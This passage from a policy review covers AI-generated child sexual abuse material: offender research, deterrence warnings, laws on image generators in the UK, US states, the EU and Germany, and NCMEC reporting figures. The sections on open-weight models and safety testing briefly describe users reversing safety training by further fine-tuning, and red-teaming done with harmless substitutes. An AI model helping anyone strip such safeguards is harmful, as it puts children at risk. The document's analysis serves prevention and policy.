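Studies of people caught with abuse images address the question more directly. *Contact sexual offending by men with online sexual offenses* (Seto, Hanson and Babchishin, 2011) combined 21 samples covering 4,464 online offenders, most of whom had committed image offences. About 12% had an official record of a contact offence when police caught them. In the six studies that asked offenders, 55% of 523 people admitted to one. Official records miss a lot of abuse, although the people who answered may not have been typical.

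That research looked at past offending. *A meta-analysis of recidivism rates* (Baskurt, Babchishin and colleagues, 2025) examined later offending, combining 30 samples with 25,978 people. After an average of about five years, 1.5% had an official record of a new contact offence. The rate was 0.6% among people whose only known sexual offences involved images, and 8.8% among those who already had a contact offence on their record as well.

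These records miss many image offences. In the self-report samples, 38.3% of people said they had reoffended, compared with 4.1% according to official sources. The gap may be smaller for contact offences. In two German treatment programmes, 3.8% of participants in one and none in the other reported a new contact offence after about two and a half years. But these participants had volunteered for treatment, and they had reasons to stay silent about abusing a child.

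These findings undermine the common belief that most people who view abuse images will go on to abuse a child. But a rate of 0.6% is consistent with the images preventing some abuse, causing some, or having no effect. Almost everyone in the official samples had been arrested, and many had been through prison, supervision or therapy, any of which might have stopped them. Nobody can observe what the same people would have done if they had never seen the images.

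A 2022 survey by Insoll and colleagues, which Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite, gives some support to the escalation hypothesis. People who viewed CSAM more often, or viewed more extreme material, were more likely to have sought direct contact with children, and many respondents feared that their own behaviour would escalate. But a strong sexual interest in children could lead someone both to view more images and to seek out children, without one causing the other.

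None of this research isolates people who use only synthetic images. Baskurt and colleagues' data on officially identified offenders run from 1973 to 2021, before image generators became widely available. Courts and probation officers may struggle to judge how dangerous such people are. In its summary of the 2011 analysis, Public Safety Canada's *Internet Sexual Offenders* warned that most risk assessment tools assume a real, identifiable victim and cannot be applied to someone whose only offences involve virtual images. It also advised against using scarce intensive services for the many online offenders who are very unlikely to commit a contact offence.

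### What warnings can do

Researchers cannot ethically send people to real CSAM to see who turns back, so Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of automated messages on internet users*, set up a fake website that claimed to offer "barely legal" pornography. They randomly assigned 419 people who tried to visit it to one of five groups. One group went straight to the landing page. Each of the other groups first saw a different warning, about harm to viewers, harm to victims, the ability of police to trace visitors, or the possibility that the material was illegal. The researchers then recorded who still tried to enter. The warnings about tracing and illegality worked best.

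*The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users*, by the same team (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024), varied the design to compare threatening messages with therapeutic ones among men aged 18 to 30. Both kinds worked. A related experiment, *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, used a fake site that offered men free pornography if they uploaded a sexual image of a woman. The warning was that sharing sexual images of people who appear to be under 18 is illegal.

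| Fake website | Participants | Tried to enter without a warning | Tried to enter after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Barely legal" pornography, 2021 trial | 419 | 73% | 48–62% |
| "Barely legal" pornography, 2024 trial | 474 | 75% | 35–47% |
| Free pornography in return for an uploaded image | 528 | 60% | 38–43% |

These effects are large for a few words on a screen, and the warnings almost certainly caused them, because the researchers assigned people at random. It is less certain that the effects would carry over to CSAM. The participants were looking for something they probably believed to be legal, and a warning may have less influence on someone who already knows he is committing a crime. The trials also measured a single decision, so a man who turned back may have gone elsewhere afterwards. The participants' age is less of a concern. Soloveva, in *CSAM Perpetrator Research Report*,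 surveyed 20,592 adults who said they had searched for or viewed CSAM, and three in four were under 35.

Search engines provided a much larger test. In July 2013 the British prime minister publicly called on Google and Microsoft to act against CSAM, and in November the companies announced that they were removing it from their indexes, filtering results and showing warnings. Steel (2015), in *Web-based child pornography*, found that searches associated with CSAM fell by 67% in the year from July 2013, while searches for adult pornography held steady. CSAM searches did not fall on Yandex, a Russian search engine that had taken no similar steps, but they did not show a matching rise either, so users do not seem to have simply switched to it.

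The comparison with Yandex makes this better evidence than a before-and-after figure alone, but Steel acknowledges that it cannot prove what caused the fall. The fall began four months before the companies' announcement, so publicity or earlier technical changes may have contributed. The companies also took several measures at once, including removing content, which makes a search pointless but does not necessarily frighten the person searching. Steel also could not rule out that some users had moved to other technologies.

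A later project showed warnings to people who searched for CSAM on Pornhub in the United Kingdom, and in March 2022 added a chatbot that offered confidential help. Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, found that the share of searches that triggered a warning was 0.101% in July 2021, 0.080% in July 2022, with the chatbot running, and 0.088% in July 2023, when the operators had switched the chatbot off for most of the month. Almost 82% of the sessions that triggered a warning triggered only one.

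There was no control group and no data from before the first warning, so this result is less encouraging than it looks. Many people might have searched only once even without a warning. The figures also count sessions, and one person can have several. The operators changed the wording of the warning twice shortly before they switched the chatbot off, so the effects of the rewording and the switch-off are hard to separate. Few people took up the offer of help. About 2.8 million displays of the chatbot led to 1,656 requests for information and roughly 68 calls or online chats with the helpline.

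Warnings may also work better on some people than on others. *Reducing sexual predation and victimization through warnings and awareness among high-risk users* (Takano, Nishiguchi and Toriumi, 2025) reports a randomised trial on a Japanese chat app popular with teenagers. Software picked out users whose behaviour resembled that of people previously involved in grooming-related violations, either as violators or as targets, and half of them received a message about the app's rules. Among women, violations and the number of women targeted both fell, and the effect lasted 12 weeks. The effect on men was limited. The message was mild and accused no one, so the trial does not prove that men ignore warnings, but it is a reason not to assume that a result for one group holds for another.

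Offenders' own accounts are less encouraging. Most of the people interviewed for *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending* had never seen a deterrence message. Those who had did not find it effective, and one recalled seeing a warning about illegal images and said, "I carried on." But a study of people who were caught will always make deterrence look weak, because it excludes anyone whom a warning stopped.

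In an anonymous survey of 11,470 people who seek out CSAM, reported in *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users*, 61.6% of those who answered the question said they had tried to stop. Only 14.0% had sought help and 3.7% had received it, while 21.4% were afraid to ask. If fear of prosecution discourages some of them from seeking help, a new criminal offence could discourage more, which is an argument for funding treatment alongside any ban.

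### Whether a new law or a longer sentence deters

No known study has measured how an AI-specific ban affects offending. The claim that such bans deter people is therefore inferred from research on warnings, and that inference is weaker than it may seem.

A warning reaches people at the moment of decision and suggests that somebody may be watching, whereas most people never read a statute. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite a UK survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse, in which 40% of adults thought AI-generated CSAM was legal or were unsure, although English law had by then covered realistic computer-made images for about 30 years. A law cannot deter people who do not know about it, so publicity may matter as much as the law's wording.

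Warnings still depend on the law, because a warning that something is illegal has to be true. Under existing law it already is in most places, including the United States if the image is obscene. An AI company could show the warning whenever it refuses a request for abuse images, and could test the effect by showing it to a random half of those users. People who run a model on their own computers would not see it.

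There is less evidence that longer prison sentences deter offenders than that warnings do. Criminologists have generally found that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. The trials are consistent with this, since the message about police tracing was among the most effective. But none of the four themes in the 2021 trial concerned sentence length, so the trials provide no evidence for measures that mainly raise penalties, as the ENFORCE Act would. A well-publicised ban that police visibly enforced might discourage curious or casual users. It is less likely to deter a committed offender who generates images at home and thinks nobody will find out.

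A ban could protect children without deterring anyone, by giving police a reason to arrest people who turn out to be abusing a child. This is a serious argument because the 2011 analysis found that between 12% and 55% of online offenders had already committed a contact offence. But those figures mostly describe people caught with recordings of real abuse. If people who keep only synthetic images are less likely to have abused a child, each search of their homes will protect fewer children and leave officers less time for cases in which the child is known to be real.

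## Bans on image generators and limits on safety testing

A ban on image generators, unlike a ban on images, can apply before anyone has made an image. It could also prevent many images at once, because offenders share and sell models as well as pictures. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) mentions an anonymous web page where the IWF found links to models offering the likenesses of 128 named victims. But many ordinary image generators could also produce CSAM without safeguards, so a law needs a test to distinguish criminal tools from legitimate ones.

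Laws against images do not obviously cover a model. UK police could charge a man over pictures he had generated, but according to the factsheet, the fine-tuned model that produced them was legal. (Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples.) Prosecutors might argue that a model is data that a computer can convert into an image, which is how US Justice Department guidance treats some other files. But Mai and colleagues point out that a model, unlike a zip file of one particular picture, contains patterns learned from a great many pictures. Researchers who tried to extract 350,000 training pictures from image generators recovered near copies of only 109, even though they had chosen the pictures that were most duplicated in the training data.

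### How each law defines an illegal generator

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, passed in April, creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a "CSA image-generator". The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The term covers any program, electronic file or service "made or adapted for use" in creating abuse images or facilitating their creation. Mai and colleagues read this as a test of the intention behind the tool, not its capability. A person charged with possessing or supplying one has a defence if they can prove that they neither knew nor had reason to suspect what it was.

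The government says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers", which is true of developers whose general models other people misuse. But the Act does not exempt developers as a group, and if a company adapts a model for abuse, any director who consented to it is also guilty. The Act leaves the starting date to ministers, and the offence was not yet in force in late August 2026, which may be why nobody in England has been prosecuted under it. The Act also creates a separate offence covering "purported intimate image generators", which includes nudification tools aimed at adults, and extends an older ban on "paedophile manuals" to guides for making AI-generated CSAM.

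US federal law has no offence aimed at generators, but some states do, and Mai and colleagues compare three of them. Texas prohibits developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing CSAM. The word "sole" could matter a lot, because a seller whose program also makes adult pornography can argue that CSAM was not its only purpose. Tennessee avoids that problem by making it a crime to knowingly produce, distribute or possess a tool designed for the purpose of creating CSAM.

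Minnesota's law regulates what a service does, regardless of its owner's intent. Anyone who controls a website, program or other service must not let users nudify a picture of an identifiable person, nudify one for them or advertise nudification. The law exempts tools that require "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill", which presumably protects traditional photo-editing software. It covers pictures of adults as well as children, but not wholly synthetic images, because they show no identifiable person.

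The European Union has the broadest rule. Article 5 of the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, lists practices that it prohibits altogether. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban on AI systems that generate or manipulate CSAM as Article 5(1)(bb), which has applied since 2 December 2026. A provider, roughly whoever puts a system on the EU market or into service, breaks the rule in either of two situations:

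- Generating or manipulating CSAM is the intended purpose of the system.
- CSAM is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of how the system works, without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. These must reliably prevent such output, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and correct any misuse that the provider observes or hears about.

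The regulation's preamble gives examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering requests and outputs. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output.

A deployer, roughly an organisation or professional that uses the system, breaks the rule only by using it for the purpose of producing CSAM, so accidental output is not a breach. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so national criminal law still has to deal with people who generate such material for themselves.

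*AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), an explainer by INHOPE, the international association of reporting hotlines, notes that the ban applies directly in all 27 member states and can reach foreign providers that put their systems on the EU market. The ban is part of a regulatory law, but member states may add criminal penalties. The pending revision of the EU's 2011 directive would also bring AI systems "specifically designed or adapted" to produce CSAM under criminal law.

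### Three hypothetical providers

Suppose one provider sells a program built to generate CSAM. Another publishes a general image model with open weights, meaning that anyone can download and run it. A third runs a site where users upload add-ons, small files that adapt a general model to a particular style, subject or person. No court has ruled on such cases, so the answers below are only the most natural readings of each law.

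| Law and its test | Seller of an abuse tool | Publisher of a general open-weight model | Host of add-ons |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: made or adapted for abuse images | Offence | No offence | Exempt until it knows, and then only if it promptly removes the file |
| Texas: sole intent | Prohibited if CSAM is the only purpose | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| Tennessee: designed for the purpose | Offence | No offence | Offence if it knowingly distributes such a tool |
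| Minnesota: function | Prohibited if it nudifies identifiable people | Probably allowed if using the model takes real skill | Prohibited if visitors can nudify pictures on the site |
| EU: purpose, or foreseeable output without safeguards | Prohibited | Depends on the safeguards | Unclear |

The seller is the easy case, except in Minnesota, where the nudification law would not cover a tool that produces only images of fictional children. A new offence also adds most here, because police can act against the seller without finding any images.

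The publisher of the general model has no abusive purpose, so it doesn't break the laws based on intent, however easily its model produces CSAM. Under the EU rule, it could be liable if it took no precautions. This is the main practical difference between the EU rule and the others, and it gives careless companies a reason to make their products safer.

A host's legal position depends mostly on what it knows. Under the UK Act, an individual who supplies a generator must prove that he had no cause to suspect what it was, but a host storing a user's file is exempt if it did not actually know. The host therefore has little reason to check, although there may be much to find. Mai and colleagues cite a study that identified 35,000 model variants on public hosting platforms that could generate non-consensual images of individuals. The EU rule is harder to apply to a host, because an add-on does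 nothing without a base model and may not count as an AI system, and because the provider may be the person who uploaded it.

### Proving what a tool is for

Intent tests protect general-purpose software, but intent can be difficult to prove. Mai and colleagues imagine investigators who seize a device containing an image generator but no saved requests or pictures. An examiner may be able to show that the program can produce CSAM, but not why someone made the program. Prosecutors would have to rely on other evidence, such as how the seller advertised the program, where it circulated or what the files were called.

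The problem is worse when the ability to make abuse images comes from combining tools. A general image editor and an add-on trained on one person's face may each look harmless, yet produce abuse images together. The UK offence should help with such components because it covers tools for "facilitating" the creation of images as well as tools for creating them. Prosecutors would still have to show what somebody had made or adapted the component for.

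Measuring specialisation is one way to strengthen the evidence. Researchers have developed methods to estimate whether an add-on specialises in CSAM without making it generate a picture. These methods examine the add-on's internal numbers or its response to random noise. A hosting site could use them to screen uploads. A related proposal would base liability for a fine-tuned model on whether fine-tuning gave it a harmful ability that the original lacked. Both ideas would bring the law closer to testing capability, but only for altered models.

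A test based only on capability would cover far too many services. In an audit cited by Mai and colleagues, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng tested whether 155 face-swap services would put a face into a nude image, and 70% did. Some of those services may be disguised nudification tools, but probably not all of them are. Minnesota's skill exception is meant to separate nudification tools from other software, but it will probably become less useful as ordinary editing software gets easier to use. The EU approach seems better on this point, because a capable tool remains legal if its provider takes adequate precautions.

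### Open-weight models after download

A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests, check outputs, close accounts and keep improving its filters. The publisher of an open-weight model loses these controls once someone downloads a copy. It may ask people for contact details and make them accept a usage policy, which gives it a record of who obtained the model but no control over what they do with it. Watermarks, which are signals hidden in the pictures a model generates, can help investigators trace an image they have already found, but they don't let the publisher see what people generate in private.

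Safeguards inside the model are also less durable. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, report that users can reverse safety training and restore harmful abilities by training the model further. Researchers are trying to build models that stop working properly if trained for a prohibited purpose. To prevent CSAM, such a model would have to resist training on the combination of children and sexual content while still allowing legitimate training on either alone, and researchers have barely explored this.

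The EU rule takes some account of this. A provider is responsible for foreseeable misuse that does not require "significant technical modification", and the preamble says that corrective measures should be reasonable given how the provider released the system, with open-source releases as an example. The rule's reach therefore depends on what counts as significant. If someone can remove a safeguard in a few minutes with a widely available tool, a regulator could reasonably say that the modification is not significant and that the publisher should have foreseen it. If that view prevailed, it might be impossible to release some open-weight image models lawfully in the EU. If regulators instead treat any retraining as significant, publishers will have little responsibility for the fine-tuned models that offenders prefer.

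Either way, enforcement mainly affects future releases. A regulator can order a publisher to withdraw a model, but people who already have copies can keep using and sharing them.

### Provider liability under German law

Providers may be criminally liable even without a specific ban on image generators. In *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026), Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues examined how German law would treat the people behind a model when a user generates realistic CSAM with it. They wrote scenarios that varied in details such as who had modified the model and whether it ran on the provider's servers. Two prosecutors from Bavaria's cybercrime office and two legal scholars analysed the scenarios as separate groups, then resolved their disagreements in discussion.

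In their analysis, the user is the main offender, and the person responsible for the model may be guilty of aiding and abetting. That person could be an independent developer, a researcher or, because German criminal law does not apply to companies themselves, a company's legal representative. Carelessness is not enough for a conviction, but it can be enough that the person recognised and accepted the risk that someone would use the model to make CSAM, even if they did not want that to happen.

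A provider's safeguards are evidence of what risk it accepted. If state-of-the-art moderation reduces the risk to a tolerable level, aiding and abetting is unlikely. Weak or missing moderation suggests that the provider knew the risk and went ahead anyway. The safeguards have to be up to date whenever a user gains access, which means at every request for a hosted service and at the time of download for a downloadable model. A researcher who publishes a well-protected model in 2026 could therefore be at legal risk if someone downloads it in 2029, when much better protection exists. Permanent research archives increase this risk because their contents are hard to change or remove.

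If a third party modifies the model, liability shifts mainly to whoever modified it last, because the original developer is further removed from the crime. Hosting the model abroad does not guarantee protection from prosecution, because German prosecutors can pursue CSAM offences that foreigners commit in other countries.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues also argue that terms of use forbidding CSAM do not protect a provider and might even help to prove that the provider foresaw and accepted the risk. The first claim is convincing, because such terms do not stop anyone from misusing a generator. The second is more doubtful. A ban shows that the provider foresaw misuse, but almost everyone who publishes an image generator foresees it, and forbidding something is weak evidence of accepting it. A court would probably learn more from what the provider spent on safeguards.

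The analysis describes a possible risk and identifies no pending criminal case against a provider. But in 1998 a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a two-year suspended sentence because customers of the internet provider had accessed CSAM. A higher court overturned the judgment, but legislation did not settle the legal position of German internet companies until 2007. Developers who remember that case may decide not to publish any open models in Germany, even harmless ones.

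### Why developers cannot test directly

The EU rule and the German analysis both depend on how well safeguards work. Developers usually check this by red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output so that the weaknesses can be fixed. A test that succeeds in producing CSAM may itself be a crime. In November 2025, the UK Government acknowledged in its *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they tested for this, and so could not verify their own safeguards.

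American developers face the same barrier. The First Amendment protects some wholly synthetic images, but a tester cannot know in advance whether a model's output will be obscene or resemble a real child. Kale and colleagues explain that even NCMEC and IWF, which may lawfully hold CSAM, may not generate it to assess a model. Police may generate it, but they often lack the money or technical expertise.

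Developers therefore use indirect methods. They compare training data with hash lists, run classifiers over it, and sometimes remove adult pornography so that the model cannot combine it with pictures of children. They can also test whether filters recognise harmful requests, or study how a model handles harmless stand-ins for illegal concepts. Some developers avoid testing in this area entirely.

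Kale and colleagues used harmless substitutes in their experiment. They trained image models on pictures of blond people and pictures of people wearing glasses, but none of blond people wearing glasses. The models could still produce that combination. Cretu and colleagues, whom they cite, used glasses as a substitute for nudity and found that models could still generate children wearing glasses after 94% of the images of children were removed from the training data. Deleting known CSAM from a dataset is worthwhile, but these results suggest that a model trained on the rest may still be able to produce it.

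But glasses are a much simpler concept than sexual abuse, and nobody outside law enforcement can easily check whether the conclusions carry over. Mai and colleagues warn that models may represent the real material differently and that offenders may adapt models in ways the substitutes do not capture. A model could therefore pass every test that uses harmless substitutes and still produce CSAM on request after release. This makes it hard to meet the EU's expectation that safeguards demonstrably work. According to the preamble to the EU amendment, the ban should not prevent red-teaming, but only where national law provides a defence for it, so a tester's legal position may differ between member states.

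### The UK testing defence

The UK has gone furthest towards solving the problem. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the government create a defence for people it authorises to test technology. They may investigate whether someone made or adapted a tool for abuse, or test whether an ordinary tool can be used for it. The second kind of testing matters more for safety, because it includes general models that the generator offence does not cover. The defence can also cover testing for extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images of adults.

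The government announced the plan in November 2025. According to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*, Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said the plan would ensure child safety was "designed into AI systems, not bolted on as an afterthought". The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more 'extreme' as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) named AI developers and child protection bodies, including the IWF, as possible testers. According to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025), an expert group was to work on protecting sensitive data, preventing leaks and supporting researchers.

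Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but it gives testers no defence until ministers have made regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve, and then authorised the testers individually. Mai and colleagues reported in November 2026 that the defence was not yet operational, so a British developer who ran such a test that month would have been in the same legal position as before the Act. The United States has no federal or state equivalent.

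### Arguments over exemptions

The best argument for an exemption is that a developer can fix a model before release but cannot recall an open-weight model afterwards. A test that reveals a serious weakness before publication could prevent harm that later prosecution would not undo. Testing would also show which safeguards work, so regulators applying the EU rule would not have to rely on companies' descriptions of their own precautions. Authorised testers could also repeat experiments that other researchers had done with harmless substitutes, to learn when those substitutes are reliable.

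The main objection to testing is that every time a safeguard fails, the model produces a new abuse image. If the image resembles a known victim, the testers have done to her some of what offenders do. Kale and colleagues also warn that exposure to such material can cause trauma, including post-traumatic stress disorder, and images or findings might leak. The UK Government's memorandum discusses the possibility that an authorised tester might seriously breach the safety conditions, and the Act allows ministers to make that a crime punishable by a fine.

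These are good reasons to restrict testing to a few vetted organisations, as Kale and colleagues also recommend, but weaker reasons to ban it, since offenders will test the same models without any restrictions. Testers could limit the number of images they generate, use software to assess most of them and delete the files when they finish.

Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the UK scheme but said testing should be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. A voluntary scheme will mostly attract companies that already take the problem seriously. Compulsory testing would reach the others, but it would need enough authorised testers to examine every new model, and publishers outside the UK could ignore the requirement.

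The UK defence will also apply only to UK offences. An American company could ask an authorised British organisation to test its model, but it could not safely repeat the test in the United States or import the images to see what had gone wrong.

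## Mandatory reporting and the burden on police

The case against Steven Anderegg, like many others, began with a report from Meta to the CyberTipline. In *Testimony of Staca Shehan* (2026), Shehan, a vice president of NCMEC, told a Senate subcommittee that the tipline is the largest source of leads on child sexual exploitation for police in the United States and abroad. In 2025 it received 21.3 million reports containing 61.8 million images, videos and other files. Few reports lead to an arrest. Some describe nothing illegal, some don't indicate where the user is, and some wait in a queue until the evidence is gone.

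### What companies must report

Section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code requires an online service to report an apparent CSAM offence "as soon as reasonably possible" after gaining actual knowledge of it. The REPORT Act of May 2024 extended this duty to child sex trafficking and online enticement, which means communicating with a child online to commit a sexual offence. It also made companies preserve what they report for a year instead of 90 days.

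A company with at least 100 million monthly users that knowingly and wilfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 the first time and $1 million after that. The limits for smaller companies are $600,000 and $850,000. Before the REPORT Act, the limits were $150,000 and $300,000 for companies of any size.

The law does not require companies to look for CSAM. Shehan points out that it also does not require them to remove what they report or to send substantive information about it. The statute lists useful details, such as the user's location, but lets the company decide, at its "sole discretion", whether to include them.

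Congress has a constitutional reason not to require companies to search. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, but not searches a private company makes on its own initiative. If Congress ordered Google to scan every email, a defendant could argue that Google had searched his account on the government's behalf without a warrant, and a judge might exclude the evidence.

No provision punishes a company for reporting too much, and a neighbouring section of the code protects companies from most lawsuits over their reports unless they acted maliciously or recklessly. An honest mistake about a borderline picture should not lead to a fine, because the failure to report has to be wilful. But a cautious legal department will still prefer to file, since a needless report costs the company almost nothing and it is the police who have to read it.

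### How the rules changed the totals

Online platforms sent 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. Shehan attributes the rise to the REPORT Act and says the higher count gives a more realistic picture of a crime that companies had seldom reported voluntarily. That is probably right, so the increase of more than 1,100% does not measure how much trafficking grew. The Act also contributed to a 158% rise in reports of online enticement in 2025, to 1.4 million.

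Meanwhile, the overall total fell from 36.2 million reports in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024. Bundling, which combines many people's shares of the same viral image into one report, explains part of the fall. Yiota Souras, NCMEC's chief legal officer, told a House committee that the 2024 reports covered 29.2 million separate incidents. On those figures, bundling accounts for a little over half of the fall, and the rest is a real drop of 7 million incidents.

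Souras took the drop as a sign that platforms were leaving abuse undetected. According to Axios' *Blackburn presses Big Tech on REPORT Act compliance* (2025), Senator Marsha Blackburn had a similar concern when she wrote to four companies, including Google and Discord, whose reports had fallen sharply even though the law now required them to report more. But one cause that Souras identified was an improvement, because Meta, after discussions with NCMEC, had stopped reporting certain pictures that broke its own rules but did not meet the legal definition of CSAM.

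### From the company to NCMEC

More than 2,000 companies have registered to make reports, but only about 300 made any in 2025, and five of them sent more than 75% of the total, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. A useful report identifies the user, includes the file and gives a location. In 2025, more than 10% of the industry's reports contained too little information for NCMEC to work out where the offence had happened. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) contains NCMEC's complaints about particular companies. Only 4% of Grindr's reports included any location, down from 35% the year before. Discord sent chat logs without identifying whose they were. TikTok routinely reported content unrelated to children, and when NCMEC objected, it reportedly said it had other priorities and could not promise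 a date for fixing the problem.

NCMEC then sorts the reports it receives. Its software recognises files that its analysts have already labelled, which saves a lot of work because only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that companies sent in 2025 were unique. NCMEC calls a report a "referral" if it contains enough for police to act on, and "informational" if it lacks detail or concerns a viral image that many people have already reported. It counted 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational reports for 2025, but these figures are only a rough guide because they add up to more than the year's total, and NCMEC does not explain why.

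NCMEC escalated about 53,000 reports, or one in 400, because they were urgent or a child was in imminent danger. Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, cites testimony that NCMEC received more than 1,400 reports a day with alerts about children at imminent risk, which would be roughly half a million a year. If the two figures are comparable, NCMEC escalated only about a tenth of the reports that arrived with such an alert.

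Most reports then go to other countries. In 2025, 77% concerned users outside the United States and 9% users inside it. NCMEC could not determine where the users were in the other 14%.

### The AI reports that were not about AI images

The number of AI-related reports is the clearest example of how a reporting system can mislead the public. The CyberTipline received 440,419 of them in the first half of 2025, compared with 6,835 a year earlier. About 380,000 of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, and none of those concerned an AI-generated image. Yet HSToday's *Surge in Online Crimes Against Children Driven by AI* (2025) attributed the rise to people misusing AI to make sexual content involving children, as did much other coverage.

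Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, traces the confusion to a single "Generative AI" checkbox on the reporting form. Companies tick it for a new AI-generated image, a written request for one, or an old photograph uploaded to a chatbot. Amazon was ticking it for possible matches with known CSAM that it found when scanning public web data before training its models on that data. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that Amazon's reports included neither the file nor its hash.

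Most of the matches were also wrong. Amazon (2026) told Grassley that it had sent 1,098,047 such reports in 2025 and that human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 of them as CSAM, or about one in 250. It retracted the rest. Amazon had set its matching threshold low so as not to miss anything. This is sensible when cleaning a dataset, because wrongly deleting a harmless picture matters little, but it is a bad way to decide what to send to a police tipline.

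NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page originally counted 1.5 million AI-related reports for 2025. NCMEC later changed the total to just over 400,000:

| AI-related reports in 2025 | Original count | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services, no actionable information | 1.1 million | Not listed |
| CSAM that companies found in training data | 12,000+ | 12,000+ |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000+ | 7,000+ |
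| Users trying to generate it from an uploaded file | 30,000+ | 30,000+ |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file, without a text prompt | 145,000+ | 145,000+ |
| Other uses, such as sexual chats | 3,000+ | 3,000+ |
| Role of AI unclear | 133,000+ | 200,000+ |
| Total | 1.5 million | 400,000+ |

NCMEC gives no reason for the change, but Amazon's retractions almost certainly explain it, because subtracting them from 1.5 million leaves about 406,000. The "unclear" category may be larger because it includes reports missing from the original breakdown, whose categories added up to only about 1.43 million.

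Only about 7,000 reports, less than 2% of the lower total, clearly concern people who generated or possessed AI-generated CSAM. NCMEC's annual report gives a broader figure of 182,000 for offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" it. That figure matches the sum of three rows in the table, and four-fifths of it comes from the 145,000 reports about users who engaged with or altered an existing file. Those users may have committed serious crimes, but many of these may have involved recordings of real abuse rather than new synthetic images.

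The 7,000 figure also understates the amount of AI-generated CSAM in the system. AI may have produced the images in some of the 200,000 unclear reports. Companies also fail to recognise a lot of it. Between 2023 and 2025 they marked about 11,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000. In June 2026 Senator Ossoff's office (2026) asked NCMEC to break down the AI-related reports it had passed to American police by whether they concerned CSAM, enticement or trafficking. Legislators would need that breakdown before writing a new law.

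OpenAI's figures need similar care. It sent 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, up from 947 in the same period of 2024. The company told WIRED that it had expanded its capacity to review reports, let users upload images in more of its products, and gained many more users (*OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, 2025). All three changes would raise the count even if the share of users who offend had stayed the same. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives a higher figure of 126,597 for the first half of 2026. OpenAI reports uploads as well as what its models generate, and it may file several reports about one person, so these are not counts of AI-generated images or of offenders.

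### Why police may need a warrant to open a file

Police may need a warrant to open a file even when a company has included it in a report. Under the Fourth Amendment, they may generally repeat a search that a private party has already made, but they need a warrant to go further. Judges disagree about whether an officer goes further by opening a file that a company's software matched but no employee opened.

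In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's filter matched one of four images attached to an email. AOL forwarded the email to NCMEC without opening it, and an NCMEC analyst opened it and all four attachments. The Tenth Circuit, in an opinion by future Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch, held that NCMEC is part of the government or at least its agent, and that the analyst had searched more than AOL had. The courts later upheld Ackerman's conviction because they found that NCMEC had acted in good faith.

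Google's software matched four of Luke Wilson's email attachments with images that its employees had previously judged to be CSAM, but nobody at Google had opened Wilson's own files. A federal agent opened them without a warrant and used what he saw to get warrants for Wilson's account and home. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, ruled that the agent had learned more than Google knew and threw out Wilson's conviction.

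The Fifth and Sixth Circuits have allowed officers to open matched files without a warrant, reasoning that a reliable match already makes it nearly certain what the file shows. In 2024 the Second Circuit agreed with the Ninth that officers need a warrant, but it let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

Because a case may cross state lines, the cautious course everywhere is to get a warrant before opening a file. An officer then has to persuade a judge with only a thin description of the file, which may turn out to be a meme. NCMEC's labels can show what an unopened file probably contains if someone has already confirmed the same picture, but they don't help with new images, which are the most likely to show a child who is still being abused.

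Companies could avoid most of this by having an employee look at each file and say so in the report. If a moderator needs 30 seconds per file, which is a rough guess, checking all 61.8 million files from 2025 would take about 515,000 hours, or a year's work for fewer than 300 full-time employees. Even if the true figure were several times higher, the five companies that send most of the reports could afford it. The greater problem is the harm to moderators, who would spend their working lives looking at such pictures. A law that forced companies to look might also revive the argument that they are searching on the government's behalf.

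### What police receive

In the United States, NCMEC sends most domestic reports to the 61 Internet Crimes Against Children task forces, which combine federal, state and local investigators. An investigator usually starts with an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, and asks the internet provider which customer was using it. No general American law requires providers to keep records of this, so if a report is slow to reach an investigator, the records may already be gone. The REPORT Act's one-year preservation rule applies to the platform that made the report, not to the suspect's internet provider.

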